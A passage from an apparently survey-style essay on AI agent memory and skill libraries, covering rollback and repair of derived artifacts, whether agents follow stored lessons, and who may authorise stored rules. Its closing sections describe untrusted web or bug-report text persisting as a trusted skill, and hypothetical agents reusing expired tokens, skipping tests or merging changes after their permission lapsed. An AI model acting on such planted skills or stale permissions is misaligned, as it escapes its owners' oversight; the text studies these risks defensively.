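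The model's own weights are also a parent of everything it writes. If an agent adds "the newest release is usually the safest" to a skill, the sentence may come from training and not from any file or run. The main experiment excluded this influence by using invented names, but the public benchmark gives some idea of its strength. In one version, a real-world fact came first and a false one replaced it. In the other, the false fact came first. Chae and colleagues left the outdated intermediate answer in memory and measured accuracy on the affected questions, counting the newer fact as correct:

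| Answering model | Outdated answer matches the real world | Newer answer matches the real world |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8% | 55% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 5% | 76% |

With no intermediate answer in memory, both models scored above 90% in both versions. The two versions used somewhat different questions, but the gaps are large. Knowledge from training seems to have made an outdated note much more harmful when the note agreed with it.

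A model's weights can also produce behaviour that seems to come from a file. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested avoided os.system even without the rule against it. In an ordinary run, the log would list the rule file as an input, so a developer could easily conclude that the file caused this behaviour.

A team can at least record which model wrote each artifact. In an execution graph, the model's name and settings can be part of a step's specification, so a new model changes the identity of every step that uses it. This is safe but crude, because the harness would redo all of those steps, including the parts that did not depend on the old model's training. For a single doubtful sentence, repeating the step without the listed sources takes less work. If the model writes the same sentence anyway, correcting those sources probably won't remove it.

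## Rollback and the repair of what was derived

After tracing a fault to its source, a team still has to undo the damage. Suppose the install skill has named the wrong version of plotlib since March. The team could restore the skill's old text, or restore the prompt, tools and memory that went with it. It could repair the scripts and workflows that the agent built from the skill. It might also want to undo what the agent did with them, such as emailing faulty charts to customers. Engineers call all of these *rollback*, but some are much harder than others.

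| What the team restores | What it needs | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One file | An old copy | Other files that assume the newer text |
| A matched set of prompt, tools and memory | Saved versions that are known to work together | Anything outside the set |
| Everything derived from the fault | A record of what came from what | Artifacts whose links nobody recorded |
| Effects in the world | A way to reverse each effect | Whatever nobody can reverse |

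### From one file to the outside world

Restoring one file is easy because its earlier versions are already saved. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a platform on which agents write dashboards and reports. Git keeps every published version, and an undo stack keeps up to ten snapshots within a session. Reverting to any of them takes no model call, so the user gets back exactly the old text.

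The restored file may no longer work with the rest of the system. If the March skill passes one argument to a lookup tool that now requires two, the call will fail. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* therefore recommends versioning an agent's prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. The team should also name a *baseline*, a version known to be good. The previous version is a poor default for rollback because it may have been in use for only an hour. The target is to restore the baseline in under five minutes and to rehearse the rollback every quarter.

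*MemTxn* (2026) presents a system that restores all of the saved memory an application can see, rather than a single record. In its rollback test, the fault must still be there after the store has closed and reopened, and the restoration must then bring back the complete set of active entries.

Restoring a whole set also discards good work. Returning to the March baseline would remove every sound lesson from April and May along with the bad one. Repairing only what came from the fault avoids this but is much harder.

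Effects outside the system are even harder to reverse. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an effect as reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot, with no outside help. A buffered file write qualifies, but a sent email or a file deleted from someone else's server doesn't. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the world, which it can reverse only partly.

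Some effects have a *compensating action*, such as a refund for a charge. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that this is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions and can fail. The compensating action may also leave some consequences in place. For example, deleting the record of a message doesn't retract a message that someone has received.

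It is safer to hold such effects back until the work is finished. *Cordon* (2026) takes this approach, with local changes to be rolled back and external effects to be delayed, audited or compensated for. *Atomix* (2026) reports a test with real email and web messages, in which a workflow stopped early for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a failed tool. Compensation let unwanted messages out in four of the five situations, and replaying from a checkpoint did so in two. Holding each message until the workflow committed let none out. But this helps only if someone notices the fault before the commit.

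Rollback can also cause new effects. Ding and colleagues describe agents that word a request slightly differently after a restore, so the outside service treats it as a new one. A customer might then pay twice. The remedy is to log the results of irreversible requests and reuse them instead of sending the requests again.

### Repairing a cascade

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing what an agent derived from a faulty source. The system handles deleted sources, corrected sources and changes to a tool's interface.

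Suppose the developers correct the stored rule "install only version 1" in June. Three artifacts came from it: a setup script that installs plotlib 1.9, a workflow for preparing a new developer's computer that runs the script, and a report on chart styles in version 1. The repair goes as follows:

1. **Withdraw.** The system follows the recorded links from the rule and takes the rule and all three artifacts out of use.
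2. **Plan.** It chooses a repair method for each derived artifact. It can rerun a fixed computation, regenerate a summary or procedure from sources that are still valid, or adjust a trained adapter. If no method applies, the artifact stays out of use. Each plan has a value, a cost and a list of other affected artifacts that need repair first.
3. **Choose.** It selects the plans that are worth carrying out.
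4. **Build and validate.** It builds the replacements in order and tests them. Those that pass return to use. Those that fail stay withdrawn, along with anything that depends on them.

In the third step, the system maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system repairs artifact i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the value of the repair, cᵢ is its cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The choice must also satisfy the *predecessor constraint*:

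xᵢ ≤ xⱼ for every j in Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the set of affected artifacts whose repaired versions are needed to repair i. If the system leaves out any artifact j in Pᵢ, xⱼ is 0, so xᵢ must be 0 too. The system also excludes any repair it can't carry out.

With λ = 0.3, the scores might be:

| Artifact | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup script | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Workflow that needs the script | 5 | 4 | 3.8 |
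| Report that nothing needs | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |

The script isn't worth repairing on its own, but the system can't restore the workflow without it. Together they score 3.3, so the system repairs both. Repairing the report as well would lower the total by 0.8, so it stays withdrawn.

The outcome depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, all three scores are positive, and the system repairs everything. At λ = 0.7, the script and workflow together score −0.3, and it repairs nothing. A standard graph algorithm, the minimum cut, finds the best selection exactly, but someone has to supply the values and costs. A team that underestimates the value of its setup workflow could lose it even if the calculation is correct.

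Zhao and colleagues tested the system on ToolBench, which contains records of agents calling web services, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over several sessions. They compared it with a version that attempted every possible repair:

| Benchmark and event | Restored by MemoRepair | Restored by attempting every repair | MemoRepair's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
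| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, interface change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, interface change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

No affected artifact stayed in use in its old form. This follows from the design, because the first step withdraws everything the links reach and the record of links was complete. Deleting the whole cascade would achieve the same. The result is still better than that of six ordinary memory systems, which left 70% to 94% of the affected artifacts available. But when the experimenters removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected artifacts stayed available, which fits the earlier finding that missing links leave errors in place.

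The share of artifacts restored is a better measure of repair, and it was low. It excludes artifacts that the system had no method to repair, so the share of all withdrawn artifacts that were restored was even lower. Attempting every repair barely helped, so the selection step was not the main obstacle. After deletions on MemoryArena, most stored records and answers could not be rebuilt because they needed the deleted source as an input.

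Zhao and colleagues also report a task score that favours their system. However, they calculate it from how many of a task's artifacts are missing or stale, so it doesn't show whether an agent did the task better.

Checking the schema alone passed 88.6% of faulty replacements, and regression tests alone passed 29.8%. The full set of checks passed none of them, but a replacement that passes could still be wrong in a situation the checks don't cover.

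### Different repairs for beliefs, summaries and actions

MemoRepair starts when a source changes. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intervenes earlier, before an agent acts on what it has recorded. New records are tentative, and the system commits one as a belief only after checking its evidence, its dates, any conflict with existing beliefs and the status of its sources.

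For example, a customer-service agent looks up an order and writes down that it qualifies for a refund. The refund tool stays blocked until the agent commits or drops that record. Suppose the agent commits it and pays the refund, and the lookup then turns out to be wrong. MemTX follows the links from the retracted belief and treats each kind of descendant differently:

- It revokes other beliefs that depended on it.
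- It quarantines summaries, profiles and index entries, so that the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources.
- It marks a reversible action for compensation, and records an irreversible one as a leaked effect.

This seems sensible, because a customer profile may combine one bad record with nine good ones, and permanently revoking the whole profile would waste the nine. But MemTX only logs that compensation is due, and someone else has to carry it out. It also gives each tool a fixed label, although a refund that someone can cancel in the morning may have settled by the evening.

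Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 cases. MemTX did best with four of five models, succeeding on 81% to 96% of cases, while the best other method succeeded on 68% to 83%. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, MemTX scored 75.6% and the best other method 77.8%, a statistical tie. In a separate set of 24 refund episodes, MemTX was the only method with which no model took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. Its rollback recall, the share of required rollbacks it made, was 100% with four models and 96% with the fifth.

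The cases favour MemTX somewhat, because Li and colleagues based them on six failures it is meant to prevent. Still, removing the cascade from MemTX lowered task success by about 11 percentage points, so following the links helped.

Withdrawal was again easier than repair. In a harder set of cases with long chains of derived beliefs, MemTX revoked everything it should have but sometimes ran out of budget before the agent rebuilt the final belief. All nine methods also failed whenever an agent copied private text into a shared summary without declaring the source, because there was no link to follow.

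### Rerunning part of a failed task

An agent may have already used a faulty memory to answer a question. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing both the answer and the memory. After someone has identified the faulty memory, the method follows recorded links to the claims, plans, tool calls and notes that depended on it.

The method keeps any claim or plan that has another trusted source. It then deletes the faulty memory, sets aside unsupported notes that still contain its details, and reruns only the invalid steps that lead to the final answer.

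In 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, this *selective replay* corrected more answers than any rival. The closest rival had a model judge which steps to repair. Wang and colleagues then repeated the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the failure came back:

| Method | Corrected at first | Failed again | Still correct | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
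| Selective replay | 128 (85.3%) | 34 (26.6%) | 94 | 5.7 |
| Model judges what to repair | 116 (77.3%) | 14 (12.1%) | 102 | 9.8 |
| Replay of every step | 126 (84.0%) | 9 (7.1%) | 117 | 24.0 |

Selective replay used 41.8% fewer model calls than the model judge, but left fewer cases correct on the repeated request. The failures were concentrated among stale memories, where an earlier deletion or update had not gone through, and 78.1% of these corrected cases failed again. Selective replay may be a reasonable choice for correcting one urgent answer, but if the agent will use the same memory every day, the model judge's extra calls are probably worthwhile.

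A second test, adapted from a public benchmark, was more favourable. Selective replay corrected 34 of 50 cases, of which 2 failed again. The next best method corrected 27, of which 1 failed again. Both tests used GPT-4o with a single run per case.

The main experiment provides little evidence about repairing derived memories. Of the 143 candidates for removal, 141 counted as having other support, and the method quarantined none. The support rule is lenient enough to keep a plan for both a destination and a budget even if the remaining source supports only the destination. Without this rule, recovery rose slightly to 88.0%, but the agent lost 1.4% of its good memories.

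### When the replacement is wrong

An agent can notice that an artifact is out of date and still replace it with another wrong one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure the two steps separately. Their test concerns values that an assistant derives from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts" based on how often people meet. For values that should change, accuracy is

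(1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes that the memory misses, r is the share of rederived values that are correct, and a is the share of the missed ones that are correct anyway.

When people changed definitions such as that of "important", a memory system that detected none of the changes returned the right value 7.5% of the time. A system that detected nearly every change and used its model to derive the value again was right 6.7% of the time. Better detection did not improve accuracy because the model was so bad at deriving the new values.

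Four open-weight models each rederived at most 25% of derived values correctly, while exact recomputation by a program got at least 91% right. When the models wrote their own programs to compute the values, they closed most of the gap, and a stronger Claude model came close to exact recomputation if it could see all the relevant records. The open-weight models were small, so the 25% figure probably understates what the best current models can do. It still makes sense to store each value with the program that produced it. A script can reliably regenerate a list of permitted packages after a correction, whereas a model that rewrites the list from memory may drop an entry.

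Another option is to store less. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared stored memory with rereading the current documents, using hospital medication records and two small models. After a document changed, repairing only the affected items used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding the whole memory. But repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading when the total included creating and using the memory.

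With longer records of about 10,000 tokens, by contrast, memory became cheaper than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the model had stopped extracting facts early. Rereading only the relevant documents was cheapest at every length, which is another reason for the install skill to read the short permitted-versions file each time.

### Rolling back a model's weights

Lessons stored in a model's weights can also be rolled back. Restoring a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, brings back exactly the old model. In one respect this is simpler than repairing a library, because nobody has to search for copies of the bad lesson. But it also removes everything else that later training added, including the good lessons. Restoring a snapshot of a whole library has the same advantage and drawback. Neither method repairs what the agent wrote elsewhere in the meantime.

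Storing lessons in a library differs most from storing them in model weights when a team wants to remove one lesson and keep the rest. The team can delete or correct the library artifact and repair whatever depended on it. To remove a lesson from the weights, it has to retrain without the unwanted examples or use *unlearning*, which adjusts the weights to suppress what those examples taught.

Zhao and colleagues tried both retraining and unlearning on an adapter. Retraining scored 91.8% for suppressing the unwanted material, and 92.5% of the retrained adapters passed validation. LUNE, the unlearning method they preferred, scored 86.4% for suppression and 84.9% for validation, with less than an eighth of the computing time. That is a reasonable trade-off, but LUNE is less exact than deleting a line from a file.

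An agent may need repairs to both its stored artifacts and its adapter. Repairing only the stored artifacts left the adapter's suppression score at 12.5%, while repairing only the adapter left 83.4% of the agent's later actions still using outdated information from the store. Repairing both reduced that share to zero and gave the 86.4% score.

It can also be hard to tell whether an adapter needs repair. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026) compared an adapter trained on examples approved under an old policy with one rebuilt under a new policy. The policies required incompatible answers in 32 training cases, but the adapters produced identical plans on 80 test inputs that didn't mention either policy. A team that relied on this test would conclude the old adapter was up to date.

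Salas therefore recommends checking the training records and building a new adapter from examples that satisfy the current policy. Adding corrected examples to the old set isn't enough, because the outdated ones remain in it. This is stricter than requiring the adapter to behave well, and Salas doesn't claim that the rebuilt adapter is more accurate.

Salas also simulated six policy changes that together invalidated 40 stored examples, counting an example once for each change that affected it. Following the recorded links found all 40, but only 34 when one important link was missing for each change. A separate check of every example the system planned to keep then blocked all six faulty sets.

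The same precaution would help with a library. After repairing the artifacts that the links reached, a team could retest the rest. This takes longer than trusting the links and requires a reliable test for each artifact, but it can find a script whose derivation nobody recorded.

### How rare rollback is

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found some form of rollback in only 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. They found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required.

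The figure of 27 is approximate. When two coders checked part of the sample, at least one of them marked 19 works as having rollback, but both marked only 11. The count also combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the world, and Ding and colleagues expect the last to be much rarer than the total suggests. Even if the true number were twice as high, rollback would still be uncommon.

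The statement about recovery results is less secure. The survey discusses MemoRepair, which reports the share of artifacts restored and the relative cost of restoring them. Most of the other repair papers are newer, and they give such figures too. One of them, *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (October 2026), tests a method that weakens suspicious memories after an attack and then gradually restores the harmless ones. An agent working with health records was 85.0% accurate with the restoring step and 67.4% without it.

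These results are hard to compare, because one paper counts restored artifacts, another counts corrected answers and a third measures accuracy after an attack. The experimenters also introduced the faults, usually with a complete record of links or with the faulty memory already identified. There is even less evidence on reversing effects in the world. *Atomix* tested ways to stop messages from being sent, and MemTX logs the compensating actions that are still due but doesn't test whether they work.

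## Whether reading the artifacts tells you what the agent will do

A team can only repair a lesson after someone has found it to be wrong. Many engineers expect to find such faults by reading the library, and this is a large part of the appeal of keeping lessons outside the model. The argument has three premises:

1. What the agent has learned is in its artifacts.
2. People can read or test those artifacts.
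3. The agent does what the artifacts prescribe.

If all three hold, someone who inspects the library can predict the agent's behaviour. If the agent often departs from its artifacts, inspection shows only what it has stored.

### What the artifacts leave out

The artifacts contain only part of what the agent has learned to do, because the model contributes to every step. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skills to nine agents, built by combining three models with three harnesses. Each agent attempted each of 87 SkillsBench tasks three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised every agent's average pass rate, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points, but on 32 of the tasks (37%) they helped some agents and hurt others.

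That 37% is probably too high. With three runs per condition, an agent that passes a task half the time, with or without the skill, would appear to gain or lose from it in 69% of comparisons by chance alone. Some cases are more convincing. In a task about sequencing blocks of exams, the skills recommended integer programming, a demanding optimisation method. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. An agent using GPT-5.5 in the same harness passed all three with the skills, in one run by switching to a simpler method after its solver stopped. A reviewer could have judged the recommended method sensible without knowing which agent would get stuck.

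A skill can also omit steps that the task needs. For a task to clean up laboratory results, a search ranked a skill for converting medical units first. The skill assumed the agent already knew which units the data used. The agent had to infer the units from normal physiological ranges, remove incomplete records and standardise the number formats. If the agent did these steps well, the ability came mostly from the model.

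Jiang and colleagues, who compared skills with records of earlier runs, had a model classify how each skill affected the agent. The skill mainly supplied a procedure, such as an order of steps or a set of checks, in 65.7% of cases, and knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5%. So a reader can learn from a typical skill which steps to expect, but much of the knowledge needed to carry them out remains in the weights.

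### Reading, testing and probing

People can inspect a small library, but what they learn depends on the form of the artifacts. They can read a prose skill in a few minutes, but they still have to guess how a model will interpret it. If the artifact is a script, they can test it and know what it does on the inputs they tested.

Numerical indexes are harder to inspect. ReasoningBank stores short lessons and gives the model the three whose embeddings are closest to that of the current task. Someone who has read every lesson still doesn't know which three the model will receive. They can try sample queries, but must repeat them as the library grows, because a new lesson can displace an old one. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the top search result was a skill meant for the task. As the pool grew from five skills to 100, this rate fell from 70.5% to 53.4% when the other skills were similar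 to the intended one, but only from 96.6% to 93.2% when they were dissimilar.

Large collections can also take too long for people to review. In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues collected 124,425 skill records from two public marketplaces. Removing incomplete, little-used, non-English and duplicate entries left 37,596. At five minutes each, reading them all once would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. No team needs to read a whole marketplace, but an agent that searches one could load any skill in it.

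One response is to let a model do most of the reviewing. In *SkillJuror*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed to confirm that 176 rewritten skills had kept their original content. After some automatic checks, GPT-5.4 assessed 968 items and flagged three, which people then settled. This saves a lot of time, but human reviewers may never see an error that the model misses. A large library may therefore be called "inspectable" only because someone could read any given artifact, even if no one has.

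### Damaging the lessons to see what changes

The best evidence on whether agents act on their stored experience comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They call an agent *faithful* to its experience if changing the experience changes its behaviour. *Raw* experience consists of step-by-step records of earlier successful runs. *Condensed* experience consists of short lessons that a model draws from successes and failures. The team removed or damaged each kind and measured how many tasks the agent still completed:

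| Change | To raw records | To condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the whole section | Delete the whole section |
| Empty | Keep the introductory line, delete the records | Keep the introductory line, delete the lessons |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Replace some words with error tags |
| Irrelevant | Substitute records of unrelated tasks | Substitute lines such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
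| Filler | Not used | Substitute strings of symbols |

Zhao and colleagues tested four systems. ExpeL gathers records and lessons in advance, Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works, ReasoningBank supplies only condensed lessons, and G-Memory serves a team of agents. The experiments used 13 frozen models across these systems, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine benchmarks covered question answering, mathematics problems, simulated household tasks and website use.

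Damaging the raw records usually did a lot of harm, and damaging the condensed lessons usually did little. These are some of the results for G-Memory on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld:

| Model | Experience supplied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Intact | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reference records from unrelated tasks | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Symbols instead of lessons | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Intact | 75.4% |
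| GPT-5.2 | Steps shuffled in the agents' own records | 47.0% |

Replacing every lesson with symbols cost the Qwen agents a single task.

ReasoningBank showed a similar pattern, even though it has no detailed records that could have overshadowed the lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks. Corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant sentences or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped. Apparently the agent did better with some text in that position than with none, almost regardless of its content. Among six Qwen3 models of increasing size, the larger ones completed more tasks but were still much more sensitive to changes in the records than in the lessons.

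### Why agents neglect condensed lessons

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the situation. The team examined website tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them. Some lessons distracted the agent from the user's request, some described a page that had since changed, and others led it to skip a check. In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. A stored lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed it, and its answer failed. Without the lessons, it opened the details and passed.

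Another explanation is that models favour the most recent text. Zhao and colleagues estimated the influence of each part of the prompt using gradients, which indicate how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input. In five Qwen3 models, the lessons had little influence at any stage of the computation, while the record of the current task dominated the later stages. These estimates are rough because they average over all the words in a section, so a section with one decisive sentence could score low.

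Lastly, some tasks require no stored experience. On questions that combine facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B scored 62 out of 100 with its stored experience intact and 63 to 65 with each damaged version of it. The model probably had enough knowledge without it.

The study is strong evidence that a reader can't assume a stored lesson affects what the agent does, but it doesn't show that agents ignore lessons altogether. A lesson that helps on five tasks and hurts on five others leaves the success rate unchanged, and in the refund case an agent followed a lesson and did worse as a result. The "corrupt" test is also mild, since most of each sentence in the paper's example remains readable.

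The lessons were also often general, such as advice to add context to a search that returns the wrong results. A capable model would probably do that anyway. But it couldn't guess that one project forbids version 2 of plotlib, and coding agents have reliably followed some such rules when the harness loaded them. So the finding probably applies less to specific rules than to general advice.

The timing of a lesson may matter as well. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents request stored experience during a task instead of receiving it at the start or at every step. This worked better than either fixed schedule in nearly all their tests, which covered four systems and seven models. Agents performed worse when the experience they requested was withheld, so they were probably using it. The log also records the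 requests, so a reviewer can better judge when a lesson might have mattered.

### Following a skill after opening it

Skills are usually longer and more specific than the lessons in those experiments, so agents might follow them more closely. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, tested this with 79 real skills and 177 tasks. They scored agents only on requirements that a strong model didn't meet when it saw the task without the skill. An agent could therefore rarely score well by doing what it would have done anyway. These are the results for four of the eight models:

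| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Requirements met after opening, Claude Code | Requirements met after opening, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 97% | 63% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% | 68% | 59% | 30% |

Even after opening the skill, no agent met more than 64% of the requirements, weighted by importance. The harness also mattered, as Qwen3.6-Max met about twice as many in Claude Code as in Codex. Newer models may well do better, and agents would score higher if every step in a skill counted, including those they would take without being told. But a team most needs to write down the steps an agent wouldn't take by default. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) likewise reports that agents skip steps in skills they have read, and sometimes do the opposite.

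An agent's results can also change because it opened a skill, almost regardless of what the skill contains. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) compared models on the same short coding and mathematics problems with and without access to a small skill library. On coding problems where DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieved skills, its success rate was 15.9 percentage points lower than on the same problems without them. The drop was 15.1 points when the search returned irrelevant skills and 10.2 points when it returned meaningless filler, so reading the skills would have been a poor way to predict the drop.

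The content mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which lost 17.9 points with the real skills and 5.0 with filler. Cho and Park chose these two models for the test because they had shown especially clear losses, and both are now old. When a model failed only with the skills, the most common pattern was an answer that showed no sign of using them.

### The same content in a different layout

If an agent's behaviour depended only on the instructions in its skills, moving those instructions into different files would not change it. Chen and colleagues tested this with two versions of the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks. One version put everything in a single file, and the other used progressive disclosure, with a short main file and separate supporting files. GPT-5.4, running in the Codex harness, attempted each task five times with each version.

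| | Single file | Main file with supporting files |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files or other resources used per run | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Share of steps that involved the skill | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Share of those steps in the last third of the run | 8.5% | 15.5% |
| Runs passed | 172 of 410 | 189 of 410 |

The layout clearly changed how the agent worked. It mostly read the single-file skill at the start, but when the skill was split into several files, it more often came back to them while checking and repairing its work. The effect on success is uncertain, since the split version's gain was 4.1 percentage points with a margin of error of 6.0. The split version did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on 44.

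Some of the differences on single tasks were large. On a task to reproduce the code for a machine-learning method, the agent failed all five runs with the single file and passed all five with the split version, which led it to run the supplied tests. On a task to index a tutorial video, it passed all five runs with the single file but only two with the split version, where it got caught up in slow transcription and repairing file paths. With five runs per version, luck could explain the second difference but probably doesn't explain the first. A reviewer comparing the two versions of either skill would have found the same instructions in both.

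Instructions outside the skills can have a similar effect. In 41 tasks with at least three skills each, Cheng and colleagues left the skills unchanged but added a plan that specified which intermediate files each step should produce and which later steps needed them. This raised the pass rates of three agents by 6.5, 11.4 and 6.5 percentage points. A reader therefore needs to see the whole prompt, not just the library, to predict what an agent will do.

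### A policy that runs without a model

An agent can't ignore a lesson if a program applies it without using a model. *You Don't Need To Train* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes AHL Studio, a tool for building classifiers that recognise activities such as walking or sitting from wearable sensor data. A language model proposes changes to a set of rules, and the tool tests each proposal and records the reason for it. The finished classifier is ordinary software that can run on a small chip without the language model. Anyone can replay it on the same sensor data and get the same answers.

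On 11 datasets, Yuan and colleagues compared these rule-based classifiers with three neural networks designed for the same job. They measured macro F1, a score out of 100 that counts every activity equally. The classifiers scored higher than the best network on seven datasets, by up to 11.9 points, and lower on four, by at most 2.7.

The rules are also easy to edit. If the classifier keeps switching between "walking" and "jogging", a developer can change one setting to make it vote over a longer stretch of data, then rerun a set of protected cases to check that nothing else has broken.

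Yuan and colleagues obtained this by severely restricting the problem. The classifier only has to choose from a fixed list of activities, and the language model can only combine components that people have supplied, such as smoothing filters, decision trees and stored examples of typical movements. A coding agent that has to interpret a developer's request and find out why a test failed couldn't work within these limits.

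Even these rules aren't always readable in practice. The classifier for one dataset has 64 decision trees up to eight levels deep, with up to 16,384 end points in total. Other classifiers compare new data with stored averages, which are just numbers. People can test or replay these classifiers, but they can do the same with a frozen neural network. The main advantage over a network is that some parts, such as the voting period, have a known meaning and can be changed separately.

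### How much each form supports

The case for inspectability is strongest when a program enforces an artifact and weakest when a model receives it as general advice:

| Form | What inspection can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that run without a model | The output for any input, by running them | Whether the rules suit new situations |
| A check that the harness enforces | Which actions it will block | What the agent will do instead |
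| A script that the model may call | What the script returns for tested inputs | Whether the model will call it, and with what values |
| A prose skill | The procedure that the agent will probably attempt | Which steps it will skip or change |
| A record of an earlier run | Actions that the agent may copy | Which of them it will copy |
| A short general lesson | What advice the agent received | Whether the advice makes any difference |
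| An embedding index | The results for the queries someone tries | The results for other queries |
| Weights | The output for the inputs someone tries | What the model has learned about a particular case |

A person learns more from reading any of the text forms than from reading weights. But reading a library can't show that the agent lacks a habit. If no artifact mentions deleting old files, the agent may still delete them because of something in the model's training. A team has to run the agent to find out, just as it would to learn about the weights.

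Artifacts make those runs more informative because a developer can compare runs with and without a single lesson, which is much harder with weights. If the conflict-checking script enforces the version rule, a developer can read the script and test it on a few requests to be fairly confident that it will reject version 2.3. If the rule is only a note, the developer should compare runs with and without it before relying on it, and again after changing the model or the harness.

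## Who may write an artifact, and what it may authorise

A developer can read and test the conflict-checking script to learn which installations it will block, but not whether someone with the authority to do so set that rule. The agent can write rules into its own library, and those rules may come from a web page or a stranger's bug report. A team therefore has to control who can add an artifact and what the artifact can permit the agent to do.

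### How a note becomes a permission

Stored items can gain authority as an agent reuses them, as with the old preferences, credentials and procedures that Ding and colleagues warn about. For the coding agent, this might happen as follows:

- A developer asks the agent to post one test report in the team's chat channel. The agent saves this as a preference, and the harness then fills in that channel for every report, including one about an unfixed security flaw.
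- The developer supplies an access token so that the agent can publish one release. The agent keeps the token and can still publish four months later.
- During an outage, the developer lets the agent skip the tests to get a fix out. The agent saves the steps as a skill, and later skips the tests on another project.

Each time, the developer made a narrow decision, and the stored version left out whatever made it narrow.

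Ding and colleagues propose two rules to prevent this. Under *authority monotonicity*, a stored item may influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and that permission may narrow but may not silently widen again. Under *scope non-expansion*, copying or summarising an item may not silently extend it to new users, tasks, tools or periods. Anyone entitled to grant a wider permission can still do so openly.

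Summaries can easily break both rules. Suppose the developer lets the agent merge its own code changes during release week, and a summary of that week's notes reads "the agent may merge its own changes". The permission ends on Friday, but the agent reads the summary on Monday and keeps merging, so the summary has restored authority that had expired. Or suppose the agent turns one project's ban on plotlib 2 into the general lesson "plotlib 2 breaks builds, so install version 1". This widens the ban's scope to include projects that need version 2.

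One strict way to apply the scope rule to a summary s of two items, s₁ and s₂, is

scope(s) ⊆ scope(s₁) ∩ scope(s₂)

The summary may then apply only where both of its sources did. Notes from two projects never apply in the same place, so the agent couldn't use a combined summary anywhere and would have to keep the notes separate. This is inconvenient but correct for the plotlib rule.

A harness has to check authority both when an item enters the library and when the agent acts on it, because a permission can lapse in between. Ding and colleagues found many systems that grant or check permissions but almost none that withdraw them or let them expire. They point out that an agent could retrieve a correct fact from another user's records and still pass the usual memory benchmarks, which only score whether the agent retrieves the right content.

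### Untrusted text in a trusted library

Agents read a lot of text that their owners didn't write, such as web pages, bug reports and tool output. A well-designed harness treats this text as information, not as instructions. But if the agent turns some of it into a skill, later sessions load it from the agent's own library as a procedure to follow. If an attacker wrote the text, they may no longer be active by then, and a filter that inspects the new request will find nothing wrong with it.

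In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills saved during earlier tasks can cause harm in later ones. They tested 21 combinations of four agents, all running MiniMax-M2.7, and several methods of writing skills. In each series of 21 tasks, an agent worked through nine malicious and nine related but harmless tasks in alternating blocks, then three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything except the skill library between tasks, so earlier tasks could cause harm in the last three only through saved skills.

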